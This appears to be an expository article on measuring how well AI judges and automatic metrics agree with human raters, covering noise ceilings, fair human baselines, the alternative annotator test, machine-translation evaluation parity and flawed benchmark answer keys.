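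*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares model judges with workers' ratings averaged by occupation. These averages have an estimated reliability of only 0.093, so even a perfect judge would be expected to correlate with them at only about 0.30. When the ratings are averaged over broader job families, the reliability is 0.731, which would raise the ceiling to about 0.85. The paper treats the 0.30 as rough context because the estimate is uncertain and mixes differences between raters with differences between the tasks they rated.

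A model judge can also give different scores when it runs again, and this unreliability lowers the observed correlation. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) accounts for this by multiplying the two reliabilities under the square root, as in the formula above. Averaging several runs reduces this kind of noise.

A model agrees with the consensus more than a typical person does when its correlation with the shared part of people's answers exceeds √r, where r is the correlation between two people's answers. This threshold is low when raters are noisy. In Vishwanath and colleagues' study of medical AI tools, agreement among the physicians had an alpha between 0.10 and 0.20. If alpha is a fair estimate of r, a model would need a correlation of only 0.32 to 0.45 with the shared part of those physicians' answers to match one of them.

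### Comparing like with like

Reports often compare the model's agreement with the human consensus to the average agreement between pairs of people. This comparison unfairly favors the model because the consensus contains less noise than any single person's ratings.

A weaker model that correlates at 0.65 with the shared part correlates at 0.65 × 0.87 = 0.56 with the mean of three people. That is higher than the 0.50 between two people, but a person correlates at 0.61 with the same kind of mean. With single people, the model correlates at only 0.46, which is also lower than a person does. The model appears better than a person only when its correlation with a mean is unfairly compared with the correlation between two people.

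The opposite mistake is to include a person's own ratings in the consensus, which favours the person because their noise is then on both sides of the comparison. Carla's correlation with the mean of all four raters, for example, is 0.79. The better model from the first example has a correlation of 0.80 with the shared part but only 0.72 with this mean, so it appears worse than Carla. Leave-one-out scoring avoids this, as long as the person and the model are compared with the same remaining raters.

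In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained raters judged how fluently language learners spoke. Two raters correlated at 0.39 on average, but one rater correlated with the consensus at 0.62, as the two formulas predict. The ceiling for a perfect model was 0.99. A program at 0.50 would be well above people if the human score were 0.39, clearly below them if it were 0.62, and at about half the human level if it were 0.99.

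*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measures the effect for labels, using Krippendorff's alpha. Models' agreement with a majority vote of people was 0.08 higher on average than their agreement with single people. Replacing single models with a majority vote of models raised agreement by 0.07. The labels didn't necessarily become more accurate, because a majority can also outvote a minority whose reading is defensible.

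### When raters share a bias

So far, the shared part could be anything that raters have in common. Suppose half of its variance comes from the quality of the answer and the other half from a bias, such as a liking for long answers, and that length and quality are unrelated. People agree as much as before, so two people's ratings still correlate at 0.50, and one person's ratings still correlate at 0.61 with the mean of three others.

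A model that uses only length has a correlation of √0.5 = 0.71 with the shared part. Its correlation with the mean of three people is therefore 0.71 × 0.87 = 0.61, the same as a person's.

| Ratings by | Correlation with quality | With the length bias | With the mean of three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Model that tracks only length | 0 | 1 | 0.61 |
| Model that tracks only quality | 1 | 0 | 0.61 |
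| Model that tracks both equally | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 |

A perfect judge of quality gets the same score as a model that has no information about quality, and both score lower than a model that copies the bias. With an unlimited number of raters, the three scores of 0.61 would all rise to 0.71 and still be tied. Correcting for noise gives the same result, because 0.61 divided by 0.87 is also 0.71.

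A second group of raters with different tastes can show that a model's agreement with the first group doesn't extend to people in general. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used SummEval, in which three experts and five crowdworkers had rated the same 1,600 summaries. One model judge's scores had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers' average ratings were reliable, so carelessness doesn't explain the gap. They agreed with one another on something that neither the judge nor the experts could predict. Making the judge 64 times larger didn't close the gap.

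This doesn't prove that the experts were right, but it does show that a single figure for "agreement with humans" depends on the humans.

Some models agree with people slightly more than people agree with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) calls these models "super-consistent" and lists four, with kappas between 0.804 and 0.813 against a human-human average of 0.801. The paper suggests that they may filter out individual slips, or that they may follow the majority view and miss subtleties that give people good reasons to disagree. The agreement figures are consistent with both explanations, and differences of about 0.01 are too small to be strong evidence anyway.

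### Clear and disputed items

In 2024, Elangovan and colleagues examined how noisy labels affect comparisons between models and people. In MNLI, one of their datasets, annotators judge whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. If the first sentence is "The council rejected the plan on Tuesday", most people would say that "The council approved the plan on Tuesday" contradicts it. They might disagree about whether "The council held a vote on Tuesday" follows, because a vote is likely but not certain.

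Five people had labelled each of about 10,000 such pairs. The researchers had Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, label each pair 20 times and took its most frequent answer. They grouped the pairs by how many of the five people had agreed. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha.

| Pairs of sentences | Share of all pairs | Between people | Between the model's and the people's majority | Between runs of the model |
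|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.93 |

Overall, the model seems to agree with the majority about as well as people agree with each other. But it does better than people only on the disputed pairs, and falls well short of them on the clear ones. The last column shows how much its errors differ from human slips. On the most disputed pairs, people agree barely more often than chance, while the model gives nearly the same answers every time.

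Elangovan and colleagues conclude that noisy labels create an illusion of human-level agreement. To illustrate this, they simulated labels from two people and a third labeller that answered at random. When enough items were disputed, the random labeller appeared to agree with the two people more than they agreed with each other.

The simplest case has two people and two possible labels. When the people disagree about an item, a random label must match one of them. Over the whole dataset, a random label matches each person half the time. If the people disagree on more than half of the items, a random label therefore agrees with each of them more often than they agree with each other.

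However, the random labeller's own agreement never rises above chance. The simulation shows that a lead over noisy people can be worthless, but not that the model's lead on MNLI is. Even on the most disputed pairs, the model's agreement with the majority is 0.37, whereas a random labeller's would be about 0.

### Testing the argument

The table exaggerates the contrast between clear and disputed pairs. The clear pairs were chosen because all five people agreed on them, so their agreement is perfect by construction, and even an excellent model can at best match it. It would be fairer to compare the model with a sixth person whose answers weren't used to choose the pairs.

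Suppose everyone labels any pair correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. All five then agree on 59% of the pairs (0.9⁵), which is close to the real share. A sixth person would match them on only 90% of those pairs. The model in Elangovan and colleagues' results matched the unanimous label on 89%. But some pairs are easier than others, and the unanimous ones are mostly easy, so a sixth person would probably do better than 90%. The model likely trails people on clear pairs, but by much less than the gap between 1.00 and 0.83 suggests.

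Selecting the items people dispute lowers the measured agreement between people. When five people split three to two, only four of the ten pairs of people agree, or 40%. A coin toss between the two labels would agree with a random person 50% of the time, so people do worse than a coin toss on these items because of how the items were selected.

The table also compares individual people with each other, but the model's majority with the people's majority. Elangovan and colleagues separately report how often labels match the people's majority, which avoids part of this problem. Individual people match it 88% of the time and the model 82%. But each person's own label helped to form that majority. If we leave out the label of the person being scored, test the model against the same four people and count ties as half, the published breakdown gives roughly 84% for people and 81% for the model.

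Ratings of summaries show the effect of using majorities more directly. In SummEval's coherence ratings, people agreed with one another at an alpha of only 0.19 on the most disputed summaries. The model Mistral Large agreed with their median rating at 0.55 but with a single annotator at 0.36, so just over half of its apparent lead over people came from comparing it with the median.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) repeats the analysis with a fair human baseline. It groups items by how much people agreed, then compares the model judge with a held-out person within each group. The study covers three software engineering benchmarks, on code summaries, descriptions of code changes and code readability. The best judges from the original studies scored below the held-out people overall. GPT-4 had seemed to beat people on disputed descriptions of code changes, but its lead shrank with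 the fair baseline.

The advice to report clear and disputed items separately is still sound. On MNLI, the model disagreed with five unanimous people on 11% of the clear pairs, and the overall score of 0.72 against 0.70 does not show this.

### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns leave-one-out scoring into a test of whether a model may replace human annotators. The test requires at least three people to label the same set of items, usually 50 to 100 items.

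The test first sets aside one person, say Carla. For each item, it measures how close her label is to the remaining people's labels and how close the model's label is. For categories, closeness is the share of the remaining people who chose the same label. For numerical ratings, it is the typical distance from their ratings. This gives two proportions:

- ρ_model is the share of items on which the model is at least as close as Carla.
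- ρ_Carla is the share of items on which Carla is at least as close as the model.

Ties count for both. The model beats Carla if a statistical test supports

$$\rho_{\text{model}} > \rho_{\text{Carla}} - \varepsilon$$

where ε is an allowance for the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The procedure repeats this for each person and corrects for the number of comparisons. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

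A model can pass even when the person is closer more often. Suppose that on 100 items the model is closer 20 times, Carla is closer 25 times, and they tie on the other 55. Then ρ_model is 0.75 and ρ_Carla is 0.80, so with ε = 0.2 the model wins comfortably. An ε of 0.2 is reasonable if the question is whether to pay for another expert, but a claim that models outperform people would require ε = 0.

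The first results varied a lot between tasks. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with at least one prompting method. The exception was MT-Bench, in which experts choose the better of two chatbot conversations. For images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on questions about colour but did poorly on questions about shape.

A model's ratings can be close to people's even when the model can't tell good summaries from bad ones. On SummEval, a small model called Mistral-v3 had the highest average ρ_model, although its ratings correlated with people's at only 0.12. People had given 89% of the summaries the top score for consistency, and Mistral-v3 also gave the top score most of the time, so its ratings were usually close to theirs.

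### Why the test needs people who agree

Low agreement among people can distort the test in both directions. If the remaining people contradict each other, whether the model or Carla is closer to them depends largely on luck. The differences vary so much from item to item that a good model's result may not reach statistical significance.

But poor annotators can also let a poor model pass. Suppose three people and the model all pick among ten labels at random. Most of the time, neither the model nor the person set aside matches either of the other two people, which counts as a tie. The true difference between the two proportions is 0, well within an allowance (ε) of 0.2, so with 100 items the model will usually pass. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report human-human agreement, and to use a smaller ε and more items when that agreement is low.

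Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), three of whom also wrote the earlier paper, propose a successor in *AltRA-Test* that doesn't require the same people to label every item. The test repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label, and measures how much Krippendorff's alpha changes. By default, disagreement may grow by at most 10%. If alpha among people is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall by at most 0.04. The test also accounts for sampling error.

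In simulations with known correct labels, this version was better than the original at accepting good models without accepting bad ones. A random labeller never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, but began to pass below that. This is because making one of three labels random removes any agreement beyond chance from two of the three pairs, so alpha falls by about two-thirds. If human agreement is 0.30, alpha falls by 0.20, far more than the permitted 0.07. If human agreement is 0.05, alpha falls by only 0.03, which is within the permitted 0.095. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

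They also tried 18 recent models on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, and in 49 of those, adding the model raised the agreement. With the best prompt for each combination, 95 passed. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 datasets. But people still did much better on some tasks. On a dataset about loneliness, agreement among three people was 0.90, and replacing one of them with a model lowered it to 0.61 at best.

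Passing also doesn't mean that a model represents everyone. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when labels came from all annotators together. When Omar and colleagues tested the models against each of 13 demographic groups separately, only one passed for every group. The other three failed for Latinx annotators.

One dataset, of small photographs, has correct labels that don't depend on the annotators' votes. People were right 94% of the time on average. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

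Agreement worked well there because the people were nearly always right. It would not expose the model that scores answers only by length. If the ratings follow a normal distribution and we rescale the model's scores to the same spread as a person's, the scores have exactly the same statistical relation to everyone's ratings as a new person's ratings would. No test based on those ratings alone could distinguish the model from a new person. To find the bias, researchers would need outside evidence, such as correct labels or ratings of answers that differ only in length.

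## Human and automatic raters of translation on the same scale

WMT also runs a contest for metrics, which ranks them by how closely their scores follow those of professional raters. For most of its history, this ranking had no human entry to show how well a person would do. Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) added human entries in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, using seven test sets from 2020 to 2024 in which several people had rated the same translations. In each, they kept one set of MQM ratings as the standard and entered the other people's ratings as if metrics had produced them, so people and metrics were both compared with the same noisy ratings.

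### Keeping the raters apart

WMT divides the texts among its raters, so each human entry combines ratings from several people, with one rating per translation. In the 2020 English–German data, for example, six raters produced three ratings of every translation, so one set of ratings could serve as the standard and the other two as competing entries.

Carla's ratings might then be in the standard for half of the texts and in a competing entry for the other half. She would never be compared with herself on the same text, but if she dislikes the style of one translation system, her ratings lower that system's average in both sets, and the two seem to agree about its quality. Proietti and colleagues therefore split the raters into groups with no member in common and had a program find the largest set of texts that every group had covered. This left between 145 and 1,065 segments per test set.

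### Accuracy on systems and on single translations

The contest uses two measures. *Soft pairwise accuracy* (SPA) compares whole systems. For each pair of systems i and j, a statistical test on a rater's scores gives a p-value. It is near 0 if the scores clearly put i ahead, near 1 if they clearly put j ahead, and near 0.5 if they can't separate the two. With M systems, and with p^g for the standard and p^e for the competitor,

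$$\text{SPA} = \binom{M}{2}^{-1} \sum_{i<j} \Big(1 - \big|p^g_{ij} - p^e_{ij}\big|\Big)$$

Suppose the standard gives a p-value of 0.01 for a pair of systems. A metric with a p-value of 0.30 points to the same system less strongly and scores 0.71 for this pair, while a metric with 0.99 scores 0.02. A rater with a p-value of 0.5 for every pair would score at least 0.5 on each, so an SPA near 50% is very poor.

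*Pairwise accuracy with tie calibration* compares translations of the same segment. It is the share of pairs that the competitor orders as the standard does, counting ties:

$$\text{acc} = \frac{C + T_{eg}}{C + D + T_e + T_g + T_{eg}}$$

As in Kendall's tau-b, C counts the pairs in the same order, D those in opposite order, and T_e and T_g those tied on one side only. T_eg counts the pairs tied on both sides. Many metrics give scores with several decimals and almost never produce a tie. Two scores therefore count as tied if they differ by less than a threshold, which is set separately for each competitor to give it the best result.

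For example, suppose the standard gives six translations 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2 penalty points, and a metric gives them 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.3, 1.1 and 1.9. Without a threshold, the metric misses the six ties and gets 9 of the 15 pairs right. With a threshold of 0.25, it gets all 15 right.

### Results from 2020 to 2024

The table shows the best human entry and the best metric on each test set, in per cent.

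| Year and languages | SPA, best human entry | SPA, best metric | Single translations, best human entry | Single translations, best metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 English–German | 96.5 | 86.8 | 58.9 | 51.7 |
| 2020 Chinese–English | 92.1 | 72.6 | 55.7 | 50.7 |
| 2022 English–German | 94.5 | 94.9 | 61.1 | 59.3 |
| 2022 English–Chinese | 87.2 | 87.7 | 47.6 | 48.4 |
| 2023 English–German | 93.5 | 94.5 | 58.4 | 62.5 |
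| 2023 Chinese–English | 95.5 | 93.2 | 52.9 | 54.6 |
| 2024 English–Spanish | 80.1 | 86.1 | 63.8 | 69.2 |

Human raters did much better than automatic metrics in 2020. Since then, the best metrics have been about as good as human raters at rating whole translation systems and usually better at rating single translations. Comparing the best metric with the best human entry slightly favours the metrics, because each test set has dozens of metrics and only one to six human entries.

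The largest gap on whole systems since 2020 is in English–Spanish, where the reference-free metric CometKiwi-XXL scored 86.1 and the only human entry scored 80.1. That entry's raters used ESA, while the standard used MQM, so the difference in method may explain some of the gap. Human entries can differ greatly on the same translations. For English–German in 2022, two entries that used MQM had an SPA of 94.5 and 92.6, while a third, whose raters only gave each translation an overall score from 0 to 100, had 66.6, about the same as BLEU. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), a study of English–Russian, suggests that raters' qualifications and the time they spend may matter even more than the rating method.

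Proietti and colleagues also varied whose ratings served as the standard. For English–German in 2023, they used each of three sets of MQM ratings in turn. The table compares these sets with GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4 to mark errors without a reference translation.

| Standard | SPA of the other two human entries | SPA of GEMBA-MQM |
|---|---|---|
| First set of ratings | 95.2 and 97.1 | 97.1 |
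| Second set | 95.2 and 95.5 | 96.2 |
| Third set | 95.5 and 97.1 | 98.0 |

GEMBA-MQM agreed with each set of human ratings at least as well as the other two sets did. This can happen when an automatic judge is less noisy than a single human rater. But the differences were small, and in five of the six comparisons the statistical test placed GEMBA-MQM and the competing set of human ratings in the same top cluster.

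### Reasons for caution

Proietti and colleagues don't think these results establish parity, partly because of sample size. The first table's 2023 English–German figures come from only 145 segments. On those, BLEU had an SPA of 88.0, hardly below the weakest human entry's 88.9. When the researchers dropped three human entries that covered few texts, the set grew to 376 segments. The best human entry rose from 93.5 to 97.1 and BLEU fell to 84.5, so the small sample had hidden much of the difference between them.

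The measure for single translations also seems to disadvantage human raters. Earlier work found that it favours continuous scores, and MQM penalties are mostly whole numbers. A likely reason is that the threshold for ties can take any value for a metric but has only a few useful settings for whole numbers.

The baseline for these accuracies is also high. One metric in the English–Spanish ranking uses only the source text, so it gives every translation of a segment the same score and treats every pair as a tie. It still gets 61.0% of pairs right, because that many are ties in the standard. The human entry is only 2.8 points above this metric, and the best metric is 8.2 points above it.

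Another metric, sentinel-cand-mqm, takes only the translation as input, so it can judge fluency but not whether "Monday" should have been "Tuesday". For English–Spanish it had an SPA of 78.5, in the same cluster as the human entry, and on single translations it scored 66.4 to the human entry's 63.8. Proietti and colleagues suspect that the translations were so good that they differed mainly in fluency. If so, the test hardly measured whether a rater can recognise a wrong translation.

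Harder texts seem to help. For its 2025 contest, WMT chose source texts that were hard to translate. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average SPA of 57% for a metric of the same kind, against 85% for GPT-4.1 as a judge. The 2025 texts also covered many more languages, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

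A metric can also rank high because it reproduces the scoring habits of the raters who set the standard, an advantage that a human rater from outside that group lacks. Proietti and colleagues point to a 2024 metric whose developers trained it to match those raters and got exceptionally high agreement.

### Ten annotators and a model judge

In *Hy-MT3* (2026), the Tencent Hunyuan Team compared its own judge with individual people. The judge combines two language models that mark errors and then give a score. Ten professional annotators each scored the same 651 translations between Chinese and English, three for each of 217 texts. Experts revised the annotators' scores, and the average of the revised scores became the standard.

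The judge picked the better of two translations 59.9% of the time. It ranked fourth among the eleven raters, behind three people who scored 60.1%, 60.4% and 61.3%, and above the human average of 54.7%. With 651 pairs, each figure has a sampling error of about two points, so the order of the top four is unreliable. The standard for which translation is better includes the people's own scores, which slightly favours them.

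The team also calls the judge far more consistent than people. Its scores for the same translation had a standard deviation of 3.3 points, against 15.6 for the annotators. But the first figure comes from ten runs of the same judge and the second from ten different people. A fair comparison would have one annotator score everything ten times, or use ten unrelated judges.

### Seventy language pairs

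Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, cover far more languages. They had professionals apply MQM twice to translations of web pages in 70 language pairs, with different people each time. They also used WMT's MQM ratings from 2023 and its ESA ratings from 2025. They gave four models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B) adapted versions of the human instructions. Stronger models were available when the study came out in October 2026, and two of the four ran with reasoning switched off.

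The researchers replaced each set of human ratings in turn with a model's and recalculated Krippendorff's alpha. On the 2023 data, every alpha was well below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. People's scores agreed with each other significantly better than with the models' scores, except on Chinese–English, where Gemini's scores agreed with people's as well as people's agreed with each other.

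The table summarises the other two datasets. The first number in each cell counts the comparisons in which the model agreed with people significantly better than people agreed with each other. The second counts those in which it did significantly worse.

| Ratings | Comparisons | Gemini | GPT-OSS | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQM, from or into English | 38 | 5 / 5 | 6 / 7 | 0 / 34 | 1 / 12 |
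| MQM, neither language English | 32 | 20 / 2 | 19 / 4 | 3 / 21 | 9 / 6 |
| ESA, by language pair and kind of text | 44 | 8 / 20 | 3 / 32 | 3 / 28 | 6 / 23 |

Gemini's lead on the web pages comes almost entirely from language pairs without English. People agreed with each other much less on those pairs, perhaps because suitable raters are hard to find and train. Some human ratings were bad. For English–Hindi and English–Thai, the two sets of human ratings agreed at about chance or worse, while Gemini agreed much better with one set than with the other. Almaghout and colleagues suggest using models this way to find ratings that need checking.

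On the ESA ratings, people agreed better than the models much more often than the reverse. The researchers think people find it easier to agree on a score they give directly than on one calculated from a detailed list of errors.

### Finding the errors

The study also checked whether raters had marked the same words. If one rater marks a errors, another marks b, and m of them match, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{a+b}$$

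If Carla marks four errors, Dev marks six, and three of them match, F1 is (2 × 3)/(4 + 6) = 0.6. In the table, two marks match if they share at least one character. In all rows except the first and last, they must also have the same severity or type.

| Kind of error | People, WMT23 | Models, WMT23 | People, 70 pairs | Models, 70 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 | 0.36 | 0.23–0.33 |
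| Major | 0.45 | 0.31–0.43 | 0.20 | 0.10–0.24 |
| Minor | 0.33 | 0.12–0.17 | 0.27 | 0.15–0.19 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.32–0.37 | 0.29 | 0.12–0.30 |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.06–0.30 | 0.24 | 0.02–0.20 |
| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.02–0.06 | 0.18 | 0.02–0.05 |
| Segment has no error | 0.10 | 0.00–0.15 | 0.18 | 0.00–0.15 |

The best models are close to people on major errors and mistranslations, and Gemini is slightly ahead on the 70 pairs. People have a much clearer lead on minor errors and punctuation.

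Part of the gap has a technical cause. The models gave the wrong character positions for at least 80% of the errors they marked, so the researchers searched the text for the words each model had quoted and used the first match. If a model marks a comma as an error in a long paragraph, the first comma is probably the wrong one, so the punctuation figures are doubtful. The result for minor errors is more reliable, because people also agreed better than most of the models on how many minor errors a segment had, and that count doesn't depend on positions.

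The 2025 WMT contest had a separate task for locating translation errors, in which a second set of human ratings competed against the automatic entries. Lavie and colleagues report an average F1 of 47% for people and between 9% and 13% for the main automatic entries. They calculate F1 from matching characters rather than matching errors, and give half credit when only the severity is wrong.

This overstates people's lead on ordinary translations. People average 40%, not 47%, on the 14 language pairs with a second human rating, and four of those pairs raise the average a lot: Maasai (93%), Egyptian Arabic (78%), Serbian (60%) and Bhojpuri (57%). Many translations into these languages were wrong throughout, often because a system had used the wrong language, dialect or script, and when two people both mark a whole text as wrong, they agree on every character. On the other ten pairs, people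 average 27% and the best automatic entry 11%. For Japanese and Chinese, people score only 12%, while the best automatic entries score 10% and 9%.

F1 also depends heavily on what counts as a match. In *LQM* (2026), the same annotators had an F1 of 0.82 when any overlap was enough and 0.44 when both ends of the marked text had to match. Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026), in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, show that accepting any overlap rewards raters who mark overly long stretches of text. They also object to the 2025 contest's method because it gives long errors more weight than short ones. One entry came first under exact matching, seventh under any overlap and twelfth under the contest's method. So F1 values from different studies aren't comparable, and small differences between metrics mean little. People's overall lead is more robust, since Almaghout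 and colleagues find it whether they count errors or characters.

### Errors that people overlook

Human raters often disagree about where the errors in a translation are, partly because they miss so many. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had professional translators review finished annotations of news translations. When reviewing their own annotations, the translators left more than 80% of the marked errors unchanged and added 30% to 41% more. When reviewing a colleague's, they deleted only 21% to 25% of the marked errors. Much of the original disagreement therefore came from raters missing errors that they would often have accepted if someone had pointed them out.

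Some of this acceptance was mistaken. The researchers planted false errors in one document per language pair, and reviewers left 13% of them unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German. But deference to a colleague can't easily explain why agreement also rose between groups of raters with no members in common, from a character-based F1 of 0.31–0.35 to 0.36–0.39 after both groups had reviewed.

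The two automatic systems in the study missed even more errors. People marked 2.7 times as many errors on their first attempt as the systems did. The systems were built on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, so newer models may do better.

### The right words in the wrong language

People have their clearest advantage over models in catching translations into the wrong variant of a language, a mistake that seems easy to spot. About 60% of the 2025 translations into Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic. People consistently scored these zero, and the alpha among them was above 0.90. Almaghout and colleagues' models scored the same translations highly because the meaning was right, even though the prompt said to give zero for the wrong variant. The alpha between the models and people was negative.

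Lavie and colleagues tested how well raters could identify translations that a person had scored below 10 out of 100. For Egyptian Arabic, a second person achieved an F1 of 98%, and the best automatic raters achieved 84%. Most automatic raters scored 76% to 80%, but a metric that never uses the translation also scored 76%. It could do this by flagging every translation, since about three in five had scored below 10.

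People also did better on Serbian (86% against 74%) and Bhojpuri (78% against 67%). On Icelandic and Russian, where the wrong language wasn't the main problem, the best automatic raters did slightly better than people.

### How an overall score hides the difference

A rater can miss most of the errors in a translation and still give it nearly the right score. Suppose Carla finds every error in four translations, and a model finds only the major ones. Under MQM, a major error lowers the score by 5 points and a minor one by 1.

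| Translation | Major errors | Minor errors | Carla's penalty | Model's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Pearson's correlation between the penalties is 0.95, although the model missed six of the ten errors and its F1 is only 0.57. Two raters can give the same score without marking any of the same errors. For example, if Carla marks a wrong day and Dev marks a wrong name, each takes off 5 points.

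Averaging scores over many texts hides even more of a rater's mistakes. If a model misses minor errors equally often in every system's translations, all the averages shift by about the same amount and the ranking stays the same. This helps explain how automatic raters can match people at ranking systems while doing much worse at finding errors.

Raters can also agree on where the errors are but not on the scores. For Maasai, human raters had an F1 of 93% for the location of errors, but Almaghout and colleagues found very low agreement on the scores. Raters who mark nearly every text as wrong throughout will match on location even if they disagree about which translation is worse.

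Almaghout and colleagues expect minor errors to matter more as translation systems improve, because the best systems increasingly differ mainly in those errors. In the example, Carla rates B three points worse than C, while the model scores them the same.

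## What a weak human score says about the dataset

According to *Position* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026), machine-learning researchers usually call a problem solved once the best system beats the human baseline on its own. But a weak human score isn't enough to show that the problem is solved. The model may be better than the people who took the test, but there are at least six other explanations, and each predicts a different result that researchers can look for.

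| Why people might score below a model | What else one would see | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The measure rewards the wrong thing | Raters who don't know who wrote what prefer the human answers | Blind comparison of references and outputs; a deliberately blind metric, which gets only part of the task |
| The references are faulty, or people wrote them for another purpose | New human answers agree with one another but not with the references | A second, independent reference; an audit of the references |
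| The ratings are noisy | The model's lead comes mostly from items on which raters disagree | Results split by rater agreement |
| The items are too easy | Many ties, and top scores close together | Harder items |
| The people worked under worse conditions | Their mistakes cluster where time, tools or eyesight matter | Matched time and tools |
| The model trained on the test or on its raters' judgments | The lead shrinks on new questions or with new raters | New questions for both sides; new raters |
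| The model is better | The lead survives all of these checks | A repeat with more capable people |

Several causes can occur together. The old news summaries, for example, combined poor references with a metric that rewarded similarity to them.

### When people disagree with the answer key

Many tests list a single correct answer to each question, and a low human score can mean that this answer key is wrong. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) had 117 people answer 30 questions from each of nine tests of social judgment and common sense. People's answers matched the key 69.7% of the time on average. On a test of whether a remark is supportive, they matched it only 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

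With about 300 answers per test, 45% isn't reliably below 50%, but it is still a strange result for adults reading ordinary sentences. On a scale from 0 to 100, people gave the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" an average of 69 for supportiveness, but the key lists it as unsupportive. A model that matches this key better than people do isn't necessarily better at judging remarks.

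Comparing people's answers helps to find the cause of a weak human score. If the answers split evenly, the question probably has no single correct answer. If nearly everyone gives the same answer and it differs from the answer key, the key is probably wrong. But people can share a mistake, such as the belief that bread goes stale because it dries out, so an expert who hasn't seen their answers should settle such cases.

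SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks from 2019, has similar problems. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) lists some of its errors. One question asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The answer key marks "yes" as correct, although the passage calls shower gel a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. Another question asks what affects an object's motion, and the key accepts "mass of the object" but rejects "the object's mass".

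Errors like these lower a careful person's score, but they lower a careful model's score too. Suppose a share e of the answers in a yes-or-no test is wrong at random. Someone who gives the truly correct answer with probability a then scores

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

If 10% of the answers in the key are wrong, a person who is right 95% of the time scores 86%, and a model that is right 90% of the time scores 82%. The person's lead shrinks from five points to four. In general, random errors at rate e multiply the difference between two scores by 1 − 2e, so the order doesn't reverse as long as fewer than half of the answers are wrong. Apart from chance, a less accurate model can come out ahead only if it can predict which answers in the key are wrong.

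Models can often learn any consistent habits of the people who wrote the answer key, because they train on thousands of questions from the same source. The people who sit the test usually see a few dozen at most. Declerck and colleagues make the same point about accidental patterns in the data, which systems can exploit and people can't.

### Hiding part of the question

To measure how much such patterns help a system, researchers can run a blind test, in which they remove information that the task requires and see how well the system still does. The translation metric that scores fluency without using the source text was one such test.

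In the sentence-pair task described earlier, labellers decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, so nobody should be able to answer from the second sentence alone. But Declerck and colleagues cite studies in which models that saw only the second sentence did clearly better than they would have by always choosing the most common label. The crowdworkers who wrote the contradictions had often just added a word like "not".

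*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) applies the same idea to questions about images by removing the images. On questions about perception, the models' accuracy fell towards the level possible from the answer options alone, as it should on a sound test. The paper also checks that the images were really gone, for example by finding answers stating that there is no image.

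If a blind model, which sees only part of each question, does nearly as well as people who see all of it, the human baseline is of little use. Repairing the test by deleting every question the blind model answered correctly favours people, because it also deletes the model's lucky guesses. A benchmark made of questions that models failed favours people in the same way.

### The conditions people worked under

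*HumanVQA* measures how much a human baseline depends on how people take the test. It uses 960 questions from ten image benchmarks, each reduced to two answer options. People got 66.9% right when they saw an image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, and 81.0% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of 20 models, 13 beat people in the first condition, but only six did in the second.

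V* is a test of small details in large images, and its makers report that people score 98.95%. Even in the better condition, HumanVQA's participants scored only 60.6% on a sample of it, with two options per question and unlimited viewing time. They couldn't zoom in, so many of the details may have been too small to see on their screens.

The pattern of mistakes supports this explanation. V* and two other benchmarks of real-world photographs make up only 30% of all the questions, but they supplied 76% of those that strong models answered correctly and most people in the better condition didn't. If people were generally worse at understanding images, their mistakes would probably be spread more evenly. *HumanVQA* recommends letting people zoom on such tests, or stating that the display limited their score.

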